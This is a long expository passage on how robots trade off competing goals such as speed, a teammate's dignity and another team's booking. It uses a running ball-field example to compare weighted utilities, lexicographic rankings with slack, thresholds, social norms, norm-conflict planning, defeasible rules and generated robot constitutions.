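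The 2016 paper takes an example from its authors' own research. In 2015, Wilson and Scheutz built a model that reproduced people's judgements about whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. The model matched these judgements by adjusting its utilities for empathy and prosocial concern. But the two researchers had not assigned systematic values to acting with empathy or to helping someone feel competent, and the 2016 paper calls such assignments "fairly arbitrary". It also cites evidence that people judge the trolley case differently if the person to be sacrificed is a child or a relative. A designer can always find numbers that reproduce a judgement after the fact, so a match gives little reason to trust the same numbers in the next case.

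The numbers are most arbitrary when a designer makes them up, as in the recoding example. The charge of arbitrariness is weaker when the numbers come from people's answers to questions about gambles or from their behaviour, as in Michigan, because someone can then check them against further choices. The other part of the objection, that no fixed utilities suit every scenario, also applies to carefully measured weights.

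Defenders can reply by letting the weights depend on context. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) argues that a person's general preference, such as valuing safety over efficiency, often stays the same while the relative importance of particular features changes with the situation. In its method, the robot asks people to compare pairs of cases chosen to reveal how context affects a feature's importance. The robot builds what it learns into its description of the features, so it does not need a separate reward function for every context and can reuse the description in other tasks. Walter could learn this way that a minute's delay matters little on an empty field but a great deal when a team has booked it.

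This reply is compatible with the axioms, which don't require fixed weights. An outcome can include the setting in which it occurs, so a single utility can rank "finished late with nobody waiting" and "finished late with a team at the gate" as two different outcomes. The 2016 objection is therefore stronger against using one fixed set of weights in every situation than against using a single scale. But with context-dependent weights, the robot must learn how each relevant feature of the context changes each weight, and someone must decide which features are relevant. A fair test would fit the weights in some settings and use them to predict people's choices in others. The robot would pass only if people's trade-offs follow a regular pattern.

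## Rank the objectives or set limits on them

A designer who distrusts every exchange rate between minutes and dignity can instead rank Walter's objectives or set a minimum standard for each one. Building codes, for example, fix a minimum width for a fire exit rather than weighing each centimetre against floor space. Defenders of this approach hold that a robot needs a ranking or a set of limits, but not weights.

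### Rankings, slack and thresholds

A lexicographic order is a strict ranking of objectives in which a lower one counts only to break ties on the higher ones. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second letter only when the first letters match. Number the objectives from most to least important, and let *a*ᵢ be the score of option *a* on objective *i*, as before. Then *a* ranks above *b* if, for some *i*,

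*a*₁ = *b*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁ = *b*ᵢ₋₁ and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ.

Slack loosens the ranking. The slack δᵢ is the amount of objective *i* that the robot may give up to do better on lower objectives. The robot starts with the set *A*₁ of all its options and narrows it one objective at a time:

*A*ᵢ₊₁ = the options in *A*ᵢ whose score on *i* is within δᵢ of the best score on *i* in *A*ᵢ.

If every δᵢ is zero, this gives the strict ranking again. A threshold is a minimum *c*ᵢ that the designer sets in advance, and an option is acceptable only if *a*ᵢ ≥ *c*ᵢ for every objective that has one. With slack, the minimum depends on the best option available at the time.

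These rules give Walter different instructions on the ball field:

| Rule | What happens | Walter's action |
|---|---|---|
| Time first | Four minutes beats every other time | Help at once |
| Dignity first | Only one option keeps dignity high | Leave Oscar to it |
| Waiting first, then dignity | Helping and asking tie at no waiting, and asking is better for dignity | Ask first |
| Time first with one minute of slack, then dignity | Helping (4 minutes) and asking (5) stay in, and asking is better for dignity | Ask first |
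| No waiting, and at least middle dignity | One option meets both limits | Ask first |
| No waiting, and high dignity | No option meets both limits | None |

These rules use only the order of low, middle and high dignity, so unlike the weighted sum, they don't depend on the number the designer assigns to middle dignity. Slack needs a unit only for the objective it loosens, which is time in the table.

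Ranking with slack can also select a compromise that no weighted sum can. The three options from earlier score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on speed and dignity. If speed comes first with a slack of 0.6, the fast option and the compromise remain, and the compromise is chosen because it scores higher on dignity.

### Trivial gains and sharp edges

A strict ranking lets a trivial gain on a higher objective outweigh any loss on a lower one. If time ranks first and asking Oscar takes two seconds instead of a minute, Walter still helps without asking, and humiliates him to save two seconds. When time is measured in tenths of a second, two actions will almost never tie, so dignity and mood would hardly ever count. Waiting works better as the top objective because every action that clears the field before the booking scores the same on it. A strict ranking is most plausible when, past some point,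 more of the higher objective is worth nothing.

Slack solves the two-second case but introduces an abrupt cutoff. With one minute of slack, Walter asks first when the question would add 60 seconds and helps unasked when it would add 61, however large or small the gain in dignity. To choose that limit sensibly, the designer has to consider how much delay to accept for the sake of Oscar's dignity, which is the comparison she hoped to avoid. She doesn't have to set a constant rate between minutes and dignity, but she still has to weigh them against each other at least once.

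Because slack depends on the best available option, an action that Walter never takes can also change its choice. Suppose Walter could snatch balls out of Oscar's hands and finish in three and a half minutes, with low dignity and low mood. One minute of slack now sets the limit at four and a half minutes, which rules out asking. Snatching and helping tie on dignity, but helping is better for the mood, so Walter helps at once instead of asking. With a fixed threshold of five minutes, the option to snatch would not change Walter's choice.

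### Planning with a ranking

Real robots make sequences of choices with uncertain results. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, developed a planning method for such cases. It builds on the Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability of each result and the reward. Their version has one reward for each objective, a ranking and a slack for each objective. The planner works in this order:

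1. For every state, it calculates the best expected total that the robot can achieve on the first objective.
2. It deletes each action whose expected total falls too far below that best value.
3. It solves the problem again for the second objective, using only the remaining actions.
4. It repeats the deletion and the solution for each lower objective.

The limit on losses has to be stricter for a single action than for the whole plan, because small losses add up. If γ is the discount on future rewards and δ is the slack for the whole plan, the planner allows each action to lose at most η = (1 − γ)δ. If every action loses that much, the total is η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ. With a slack of 60 seconds and γ = 0.95, each action may lose at most three seconds.

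Wray and colleagues tested the method on route planning for a car that can drive itself on main roads. For an attentive driver, the planner puts arriving quickly first but accepts up to ten seconds' delay to use roads where the car can take over. For a tired driver, it puts reducing fatigue first. On street maps from ten cities, it chose direct routes for attentive drivers and longer self-driving routes for tired ones. The largest problem, in New York, took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor, compared with four hours for a weighted sum. On a graphics processor, it took under nine minutes. The tests used 2015 hardware and involved no drivers, but the comparison suggests that ranking need not take much more computation than weighting.

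The paper also proves that some of these plans cannot result from any fixed set of weights. The proof uses a ranking that changes with the situation, with one objective first in some states and the other first in the rest, so the result does not apply to weights that also change with the situation. When a robot has a short list of options whose outcomes are certain, a designer can always reproduce a fixed strict ranking by making each weight far larger than the next.

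The imitation fails once risks can be arbitrarily small, because a strict ranking then violates the continuity axiom. If avoiding injury to bystanders comes strictly first, Walter may stand still, since almost every movement carries some risk. Wray and colleagues introduced slack partly because a strict order rules out taking even a minimal risk for a large saving.

Others keep the strict ranking and give up the axiom. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a robot that must shut down when its user tells it to, but otherwise work competently. With a single ordinary utility, enough success at the task could outweigh obedience. They instead use a lexicographic utility, a list of numbers that the robot compares in order, so that no amount of success can make up for ignoring the instruction.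 *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes axioms for ranked objectives in sequences of decisions. A strict ranking is therefore coherent, but that does not make it a good way to choose between speed and dignity.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) optimizes the objectives in order of priority, with a small tolerance at each level. Its first objective can be to minimize the worst single cost along the way instead of the total. For Oscar, one public humiliation may matter more than ten slight irritations that add up to the same score. The planner has to keep track of the worst cost so far, much as an agent with a nonlinear utility has to keep track of its past rewards.

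### Side effects and the price of avoiding them

Researchers have also used slack to limit negative side effects, which are unwanted results of a robot's actions that its designers left out of its model. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) rank the assigned task first and avoiding side effects second, and allow slack on the task. In one example, a robot pushes a box to its destination by the quickest route and dirties a rug, because its model doesn't include the harm to the rug.

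*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), a longer journal paper by the same researchers, explains why they rank the objectives instead of weighting them. The time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units, and weighting them takes a lot of tuning and may give no guarantee about how well the robot will do its task. With a ranking, the user knows in advance the most that task performance can fall, which is called the slack. The robot gathers feedback about the harm it causes, trains a model to predict the penalty in new situations, and then plans again within the slack.

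The paper also gives a way to calculate the slack. The planner finds the best expected result for the task, deletes every action that causes a side effect, and finds the best result again. The difference between the two results is the smallest slack that allows the planner to avoid all side effects. If low dignity counts as a side effect on the ball field, the planner deletes "Help at once", and the best time rises from four minutes to five, so the slack is one minute. If anything short of high dignity counts, only "Leave Oscar to it" remains and the slack is five minutes. With this method, the designer decides what counts as a side effect instead of guessing the slack, and can see how many minutes that decision adds to the task.

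The tests used two simulated domains, each with five grids of 15 by 15 cells. In one, an agent pushed a box across surfaces that it could damage slightly (a penalty of 5) or severely (10). In the other, a car could cross puddles slowly at a cost of 2 or quickly at a cost of 1. Crossing quickly splashed water, with a penalty of 10 if pedestrians were near and 5 otherwise. The agents learned about these penalties from several kinds of simulated feedback:

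- Corrections, in which a person stops the agent and names a better action, needed the fewest examples.
- Strict approval, in which a person rejects every harmful action, greatly reduced the harm after 500 queries. Random questions about the exact penalty did as well.
- Lenient approval, in which a person rejects only severe harm, left the agent ignorant of mild harm.
- Demonstrations did not always work, since they gave the agent no information about situations that the demonstrator never entered.

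As the slack grew from 40 to 100 per cent of the calculated minimum, the penalties tended to fall, while performance on the task worsened only slightly. A weighted-sum method did poorly with penalties learned from feedback but much better with exact penalties, sometimes coming close to an agent with perfect knowledge. This favours ranking when a robot has only estimates of the harm, as Walter would. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to adapt the weighted method from a setting with different assumptions.

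Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their planner will use all its slack for a minimal improvement. In their illustration, an agent is allowed to give up half of its expected task reward to avoid side effects. Giving up only a quarter would leave a penalty of three units, which many users would prefer. But an agent that stops giving up reward when the improvement is too small has to compare task reward with harm, so it still needs an exchange rate between them.

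Their ranking also puts the robot's task above the pedestrians. With no slack, the car would splash everyone it passed, because driving fast serves its task better. The researchers restrict the method to harms that are undesirable but not critical to safety. A dirty rug fits that description, but Oscar might reasonably object to treating harm to his dignity as a side effect of clearing balls.

Later work applies the same structure more widely. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) applies it to several agents whose actions cause harm in combination. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets an agent choose which kind of feedback to request in different situations, and tests this in four simulated domains. For example, Walter might accept a correction while Oscar is busy and ask him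 a direct question when Oscar is resting.

### Rules that veto actions

A threshold can also be a rule that forbids an action outright. Wilson and colleagues discuss a robot architecture of this kind by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues. Its central component, the ethical governor, checks possible actions against a set of ethical rules before the robot acts. A rule against pushing people, for instance, would stop the robot from throwing someone in front of a runaway trolley, even if that action had the highest utility.

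When every available action breaks a rule, the robot prefers the action with the greatest utility and the one that breaks the fewest rules. These criteria can favor different actions, and the 2016 description does not specify which takes precedence. Suppose the rules on the ball field require no waiting and high dignity. Helping and asking each break only the dignity rule, and leaving Oscar alone breaks only the waiting rule, so utility has to decide. Walter asks under the first set of weights from the earlier table and leaves Oscar alone under the second.

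Wilson and colleagues make the more general criticism that such systems still rely on utilities to resolve conflicts between rules. The exchange rates are not apparent in easy cases, but they are still needed in the cases where people most want guidance. Counting violations is also crude, because being three minutes late counts the same as being three hours late, and a slight embarrassment counts the same as a public humiliation. The 2016 paper adds that checking rules before each action misses long-term effects, which matter most for solidarity and for relations with neighbours. A rule may permit Walter to help today, even though helping every day would gradually convince Oscar that nobody needs him.

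The designer could rank the rules, so that Walter gives up the dignity rule before the waiting rule. Walter would then choose between helping and asking, and would ask because that does less damage to dignity. She could also lower a limit until some action meets it. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest having a person change the environment when side effects are unavoidable, for example by removing the rug. The organisers of the ball field could give Oscar fewer balls at the start, so that he finishes on time without help and the conflict never arises.

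### A guaranteed share for each teammate

Limits can protect people from one another's claims as well as from the robot's. A robot that hands out parts, attention or tasks to several people can raise the team's output by favouring the most skilled, but the others may get almost nothing. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets a minimum rate at which the robot must select each person.

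A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing several slot machines. The agent has to try each option often enough to learn its value while mostly choosing the best one. Here the options are teammates, and the robot learns their skill by watching them perform. The constraint is that each person receives at least a proportion *v* of the resource over the task.

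The drop in success rate from guaranteeing each teammate a minimum share is easy to calculate once everyone's skill is known. Suppose one of two teammates succeeds nine times in ten and the other six times in ten. Giving everything to the better one yields a success rate of 0.9. If the other is guaranteed a quarter, the rate falls by 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.6) to 0.825. Claure and colleagues proved guarantees on their algorithm's performance and ran a large user study with different minimum shares. The level of fairness significantly affected users' trust in the system.

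That finding gives even a designer who cares only about the team's future work a reason to care about the share, because people who distrust a robot may stop cooperating with it. But a share is much easier to measure than dignity. For example, Walter could guarantee Oscar a quarter of the balls and still make him feel he was being given charity.

### Turning care values into constraints

Somebody has to translate a value such as dignity into a limit that software can check. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, followed this process inside a commercial robotics company. The project concerned software that steers a wheeled robot, the PAL Tiago, around people in care settings.

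Landuyt interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers and found that the two groups meant different things by the same care values. He then drew up a "prospective value hierarchy", which connects each value to more specific requirements and finally to technical constraints. He judged the robot's movement by measures that included intrusion into personal space and abrupt acceleration. Engineers can test a limit on either measure, unlike an instruction to be considerate.

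The finished system still contained weights, because its controller chose movements with a cost function, a formula that adds up weighted penalties. An appendix to the thesis calls these weights the "magic numbers" of ethics. The engineers had used the constraints to determine what to measure, but the controller still needed weights to balance a smoother path against a faster one. Landuyt advises documenting such settings as ethical decisions so that they are not mistaken for technical defaults.

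In the last phase, 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compared the robot's behaviour in different scenarios and judged identical behaviour differently depending on the care setting. A distance that seems respectful in one place may seem cold in another, so one constraint for every setting would fail for much the same reason as one set of weights. The study covers one company and a small number of people. It shows that such disagreement occurs but does not measure how common it is. The engineers reported that the method helped them structure knowledge they had previously left unspoken.

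### Changing the order with the context

If the right order depends on the setting, the robot can switch between several orders. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) assigns a ranking to each context. Its warehouse robot normally puts quick delivery first, but it puts avoiding damage first on slippery floors and workers' convenience first in narrow corridors where people are working. Walter could similarly put waiting first when a team has booked the field and dignity first when nobody has.

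Switching between rankings can trap the robot in a loop, because the ranking for one area may send it into a corridor and the ranking for the corridor may send it straight back. The planner of Rustagi and colleagues detects such loops and revises the plans for the less important contexts until the robot can reach its goal from everywhere. In the simulated warehouse, the robot completed 83 per cent of its deliveries without this repair and all of them with it. In five trials on a small physical robot, the robot did not reach its goal without the repair; with the repair, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on avoiding damage and 0.93 on sparing workers inconvenience.

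The robot did less well when it had to infer the contexts from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert. It completed 96 per cent of the warehouse tasks but only 63 per cent of those in a simulated taxi. The experiment also equated workers' inconvenience with the robot's use of narrow corridors, without asking any workers.

When contexts overlap, a further ranking decides which one applies. In the warehouse, slippery floors outrank worker zones, so in a corridor that is both slippery and full of workers, the robot puts avoiding damage first, delivery second and the workers last. This order is a judgement about whose interests matter. It may be sensible, but few workers would ever see the setting that contains it. Rustagi and colleagues say that such priorities often rest on experts' subjective input and have serious ethical implications.

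### Are limits easier to defend than weights?

Defenders of rankings and limits can concede that someone has to choose them, but argue that they are easier to justify and check than weights. The next team can tell whether it had to wait, and Oscar can say whether the robot took over without asking. But neither can tell from one afternoon whether Walter gave dignity a weight of 0.25, because a weight shows up only in the pattern of many choices. People can also agree on a limit without agreeing on weights. Oscar may accept "never make the next team wait" out of courtesy, and the groundskeeper may accept it because of the booking fees, although they would never agree on the value of a minute.

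Saisubramanian and colleagues make a similar case for keeping the objectives separate. They argue that users can more easily understand and control the trade-off, and that learning about side effects cannot corrupt the robot's model of its task. The second advantage follows from the design, but the first is a claim about people, which experiments with simulated users do not test.

The reply is strongest for limits on things that people can observe directly. It is weaker when outcomes are uncertain, because no robot can guarantee that the next team will never wait. A designer can instead limit the probability of waiting to, say, one in a hundred. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) ranks related objectives called quantiles, such as the finishing time that the robot meets in 99 runs out of 100. The paper also reports an earlier result that planners can turn a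 problem with limits into a series of ranked problems with slack, so the two methods are more similar than they appear. Limiting probabilities also makes dignity easier to handle, because the planner needs only the probability of a humiliation. Averaging dignity over possible outcomes would require a numerical score for each level of dignity.

Someone who chooses a limit of one in a hundred over one in ten has still compared the harm of waiting with what must be given up to prevent it. People who write building codes make the same kind of comparison when they decide how wide a fire exit should be, but they make it once, in public, and critics can challenge the number before anyone relies on it. A limit on dignity is harder to set this way because the designer must first know which actions people in that setting would find disrespectful.

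## Follow social norms

A designer who doesn't know what Oscar would find disrespectful can start from how people on playing fields treat one another. A social norm is a shared expectation about how to act in a given situation. Someone who holds a door open for a stranger doesn't weigh the seconds lost against the stranger's comfort, and will probably never get anything in return. Wilson and colleagues suggest that norms like this may implicitly capture the long-term benefits of cooperating. If so, a community has already settled many trade-offs between speed, dignity and other people's convenience, and a robot can act well by recognising which norm applies. Norms also make people more predictable, so Oscar could anticipate what Walter would do if Walter followed them.

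### Three norms for the ball field

Wilson and colleagues describe each norm by an action and a list of conditions. If the current situation matches the conditions, the robot can choose that action. They propose three norms for Walter:

- Permission norm: a robot that is free to help asks first, and helps if its teammate agrees.
- Subordinate norm: a robot that ranks below its teammate helps with trivial, low-risk jobs without asking.
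- Booking norm: a team doesn't keep another group from a field that the group has reserved.

The table lists the conditions, with the errors in the printed formulas corrected. R is the robot, H the human teammate, α the helping action, *t* the team's task, σ the field and ρ the next team's reservation.

| Condition | Formula | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has no other task waiting | Queue(R) = ∅ | All three |
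| The robot is able to help | Req(α) − Cap(R) = ∅ | All three |
| Nobody else is doing the job | ∀*x* ¬doing(*x*, α) | All three |
| Nobody expects the robot to help | ¬O do(R, α) | Permission |
| More trust in the robot is desirable | D increase(trust(H, R)) | Permission |
| The job is trivial and carries little risk | E[failed(α)] < θ | Subordinate |
| The robot is the human's subordinate | subordinate(R, H) | Subordinate |
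| The current task uses the field | σ ∈ Req(*t*) | Booking |
| The task will finish too late | completionTime(*t*) > startTime(ρ) | Booking |
| Another group has a reservation | has(other, ρ) | Booking |
| The reservation needs the field | σ ∈ Req(ρ) | Booking |
| The helping action will finish in time | completionTime(α) ≤ startTime(ρ) | Booking |

O means "it is obligatory that", D means "it is desirable that", and E stands for an expected value.

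Asking takes a moment, so the permission norm makes the current task somewhat less efficient. Wilson and colleagues count its benefits under solidarity. Oscar learns that Walter doesn't act on impulse, feels that his wishes matter, and can tell Walter things it didn't know, such as that he wants the exercise or worries that the robot will scuff the orange balls. Asking may also save time later, if Oscar replies that Walter can always help. The trust this builds could matter more in other jobs. Wilson and colleagues imagine a robot that has to collect red balls, which are food, near yellow balls that turn into poisonous gas when touched. People would want a robot with a record of leaving other balls alone. The norm has little direct benefit for anyone outside the team.

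The subordinate norm promotes efficiency because Walter starts at once, the work finishes sooner, and Oscar is free for other things. It can also build solidarity, because Oscar learns that he can count on the robot for small jobs. Its effect on prosocial concern depends on how the two behave in public. If Oscar demeans the robot, even as a joke, it may trouble onlookers.

The booking norm mainly serves prosocial concern and is more flexible than a rule such as "finish by seven". If the next team is late, Walter can leave Oscar to work and step in only when the first players arrive. This gives Oscar more time to finish by himself, and the players wait only briefly.

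### Errors in the printed conditions

The 2016 paper gives the formula for the robot's ability as Req(α) − Cap(R) ≠ ∅, where Req(α) is the set of things the action requires and Cap(R) is the set of things the robot can do. The difference is the set of requirements the robot cannot meet. The printed formula holds only when this set is not empty, so Walter would offer help only with jobs it cannot do. The description beside the formula is "Robot is capable of doing other task", so the condition should be Req(α) − Cap(R) = ∅. The same slip occurs in all three norms.

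The last condition of the booking norm has a similar error. The helping action is supposed to finish in time, but the printed formula is completionTime(α) > startTime(ρ), which holds only when the action finishes too late. The sign should be ≤. Even then, the condition is too weak if α means picking up a single ball, which Walter could do in ten seconds without clearing the field. The surrounding text makes clear that Walter should act if doing so is likely to free the field in time, so the formula should use the time at which the whole task finishes with his help.

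The subordinate norm also has a smaller error, in that it uses *x* where it should use the action α. The norm's threshold θ is the highest acceptable cost of failure, so the designer should compare it with an expected cost. For example, a one-in-fifty chance of ruining a £10 ball has an expected cost of 20p.

Under the corrected ability condition, Walter doesn't meet all the requirements if it doesn't know which bin takes the orange balls. None of the norms then applies, so Walter doesn't even ask, although asking is the easiest way to find out. A designer could avoid this problem by excluding from Req(α) anything that Oscar can explain in his answer.

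### Walter's norms conflict

Working alone, Oscar would run three minutes into the next team's booking, so the booking norm applies and Walter should help. Walter can satisfy this norm by helping at once (four minutes) or by asking first (five minutes). Suppose that Walter also counts as Oscar's subordinate, that nobody has told it to help, and that its designer wants Oscar to trust it more. Then the permission norm applies, so Walter should ask first, but the subordinate norm also applies, so it should help without asking.

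A designer could try to remove this conflict by treating a subordinate's help as an obligation. The permission norm would then no longer apply, because it covers only cases where the robot has no obligation to help. But a designer who fills in the formula that way has decided that a minute of work matters more than Oscar's dignity.

Other conflicts are harder to remove by redefining a norm. If the booking began in four and a half minutes, asking would make the team half a minute late, and the permission norm would conflict with the booking norm. The two norms would also conflict if Oscar refused, because Walter would have to ignore his answer or let the next team wait three minutes. Wilson and colleagues expect a robot to prefer an action that matches a norm, but they give no procedure for choosing between norms that support different actions.

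### Suspending a norm at a cost

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) provides a procedure for robots whose actions have uncertain results. Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm conflict as a case where a robot ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. In standard logics of obligation, a single conflict absurdly makes everything obligatory. If Walter must ask and must also help without asking, then Walter must also throw the balls over the fence. The procedure avoids this by working out which norms the robot should keep and which it should suspend, and for how long.

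They write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as G ("always") and U ("until"), to ordinary logic. Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot shares two rooms with a person and has four norms, each with a weight:

| Norm | In temporal logic | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't talk to a person who is talking | G (¬talk(*r*) U ¬talking(*h*)), for every person *h* | 5 |
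| Avoid damage to the robot | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Keep people from injury | G ¬injured(*h*), for every person *h* | 40,000 |

At each step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending norm *i* at step *n* adds a penalty of γⁿ*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the norm's weight and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. The planner searches for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

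In one scenario, a puddle would damage the robot if it vacuumed up the water, but the puddle will evaporate in three steps. Waiting breaks the cleaning norm three times, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97, whereas vacuuming up the water carries a penalty of 200. The robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if the person makes a mess there.

In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor, and at each step the person has a one-in-eight chance of changing rooms. Leaving the glass for a single step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot but costs only 200, so the robot vacuums it up.

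The robot has a third option if it can warn the person, who is on the phone in the other room. Getting there takes one step, and the call will still be going on with probability 0.8, so the interruption has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot can leave the glass there forever, which costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

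Most people would probably approve of the interruption, but the decision to leave the glass depends on the discount factor γ. If γ were 0.999 and the room, the person and the weights stayed the same, the total penalty for a permanently dirty room would be 1,000 instead of 100, and the robot would do better to damage itself and clear the glass at once. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether a later violation should count for less than an earlier one.

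The same method would give Walter an exchange rate. The designer could write the permission norm as "do not help until Oscar agrees", with weight *w*ₚ, and the booking norm as "keep the field clear during another team's booking", with weight *v*. Suppose Oscar doesn't answer, each step lasts a minute, and we ignore the discount. Helping without permission for four minutes then incurs a penalty of 4*w*ₚ, and making the next team wait three minutes incurs a penalty of 3*v*. Walter helps if 4*w*ₚ is less than 3*v*. Writing the objectives as norms still leaves weights to decide the conflict between them.

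Kasenberg and Scheutz first suggest ranking the norms, then weighting those that have equal priority or that the ranking cannot compare. A critic of weights would object to using them in exactly those cases. The system they tested uses weights throughout, and they leave strict rankings to future work.

Unlike a single reward, this method makes the robot's reasons explicit. If someone blames the robot for interrupting a phone call, its designers can point to the norm it suspended and the injury it was trying to prevent. However, computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at every step, and 20 norms give more than a million. The method also assumes that the robot knows the probability of every result of its actions, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

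### Rules with exceptions

People can also settle conflicts between norms before the robot starts work. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with defeasible rules, which hold by default but give way to listed exceptions. Each rule has the form "when A then B unless C", where C is called a defeater. The researchers chose "unless" over "if A and not C, then B" after advice from lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and because it makes rules with several exceptions easier to read.

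They also have a philosophical reason to avoid adding up scores. Following Shelly Kagan, they argue that morally relevant factors don't contribute separately to a total, because the importance of one factor can depend on which others are present.

Their example is a hypothetical care robot whose user refuses medicine. Respect for the user's autonomy favours accepting the refusal, and preventing harm favours giving the medicine. The robot's response depends on how critical the medicine is to the user's health and how soon the user needs it:

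| Medicine | Situation | Robot's response to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma inhaler | Critical and urgent | Give it and call for support within one minute |
| Antibiotic | Critical but less urgent | Give it and call for support within two hours |
| Vitamin | Not critical | Don't give it, and count the refusal |
| Vitamin, after ten refusals in a row | Not critical, but a repeated pattern | Call for support and reset the count |

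The principle that prevails depends on whether the medicine is critical. The time the robot has to try again depends on how urgent the medicine is, so a user who refuses an antibiotic may still change her mind. If she refuses a vitamin, her autonomy comes first until the refusals themselves become concerning.

Even a rule this simple is hard to turn into code. The written rule has the robot hold off for two hours if a critical medicine has moderate or low urgency. The code makes this exception only for urgency below medium, so a medicine of medium urgency triggers the one-minute response. The code also has the robot act within two hours rather than after them, so a robot that tried again after five minutes with a low-urgency medicine would comply with the code but not with the written rule.

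A deeper objection is that the robot in the inhaler example must give medicine to someone who has refused it, whether or not that person understands the consequences. Many people would want an exception for a patient who does. The format allows one, but Townsend and colleagues admit there is no guarantee that the designers have found every exception. They also warn against always putting harm prevention first, since the harm may be minor and the infringement of autonomy serious.

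In Townsend and colleagues' scheme, the robot carries out only choices that people have made. Health workers, carers and patients decide on the rules, the exceptions and their order of priority. They are asked to use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means choosing as if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. On the ball field, the people writing the rules would have to accept that they might be Oscar or a player in the next team. The researchers have not yet gathered such views for the medication case.

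Walter might follow a rule that he asks Oscar when an orange ball is nearby. If asking would make the team late, Walter would help at once, unless Oscar had already refused, in which case Walter would tell him how much time is left. This rule resolves each of the conflicts above without weights or a common unit. However, it puts Oscar's refusal above any delay to the next team. That may be right for a delay of three minutes, but someone would have to add another exception for a delay of half an hour. As people divide the cases more finely, they have to make more comparisons between dignity and waiting.

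### Constitutions in plain language

Writing exceptions by hand is slow, but language models can read and write rules in ordinary English. Some engineers therefore give a robot a written constitution, a list of rules that the model reads before it judges an action. The Independent's *Google reveals plan to try and stop robots from killing humans* described an early example from Google in January 2024. That constitution started from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. It also barred robots from tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, which would rule out almost all of Walter's work with Oscar.

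Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generate more detailed constitutions from pictures. The process at Google DeepMind has these steps:

1. A model looks at a real scene from a home or office and proposes a change that would make it riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
2. An image generator makes the change.
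3. The model invents contexts and instructions for the new scene, and writes rules against the undesirable ones.
4. Another process goes through the rules and keeps those that add something new without creating an ethical conflict.
5. A model imagines a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases or reaches a set number of rounds.

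The amendments work much like defeaters. A robot that strictly followed Asimov's law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law allows the robot to minimise harm instead.

To test the results, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of situations and instructions based on images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The score is the percentage of cases in which a model's answer about whether an instruction is undesirable matches people's answer. They compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. In an adversary version, they also told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

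| Constitution | Normal agreement | Agreement as adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, without amendments | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 128 generated rules, ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| Two-line "good person" constitution, one amendment | 88.8% | 61.3% |

Under normal conditions, the constitutions made little difference, and one set of generated rules did worse than no constitution. The model apparently already knew most of what people find acceptable. Detailed rules helped much more when the researchers reversed the model's values, because a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" leaves little room for a different idea of what is good. But the comparison with no constitution is not quite fair, because the model without one had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, while the others only had to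 judge whether it broke a rule. The constitution that did best on average was about 300,000 characters long, the length of a short book. Few people who work with a robot would read it, which weakens the argument that written rules are easy to inspect.

One of the generated constitutions includes a rule to "obtain consent before performing any actions". This rule states the permission norm without its conditions, so Walter would have to ask Oscar before every ball to follow it literally. The same constitution also requires the robot to follow instructions carefully and deal with potential problems proactively, but it doesn't rank these duties. Sermanet and colleagues leave to future work a fuller method for detecting and resolving conflicts between rules.

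The benchmark tests whether a model can reject undesirable instructions. Walter has to choose between asking, helping and leaving Oscar to it, and most people would tolerate all three. A robot could get a perfect score on the benchmark and still be unable to choose among them.

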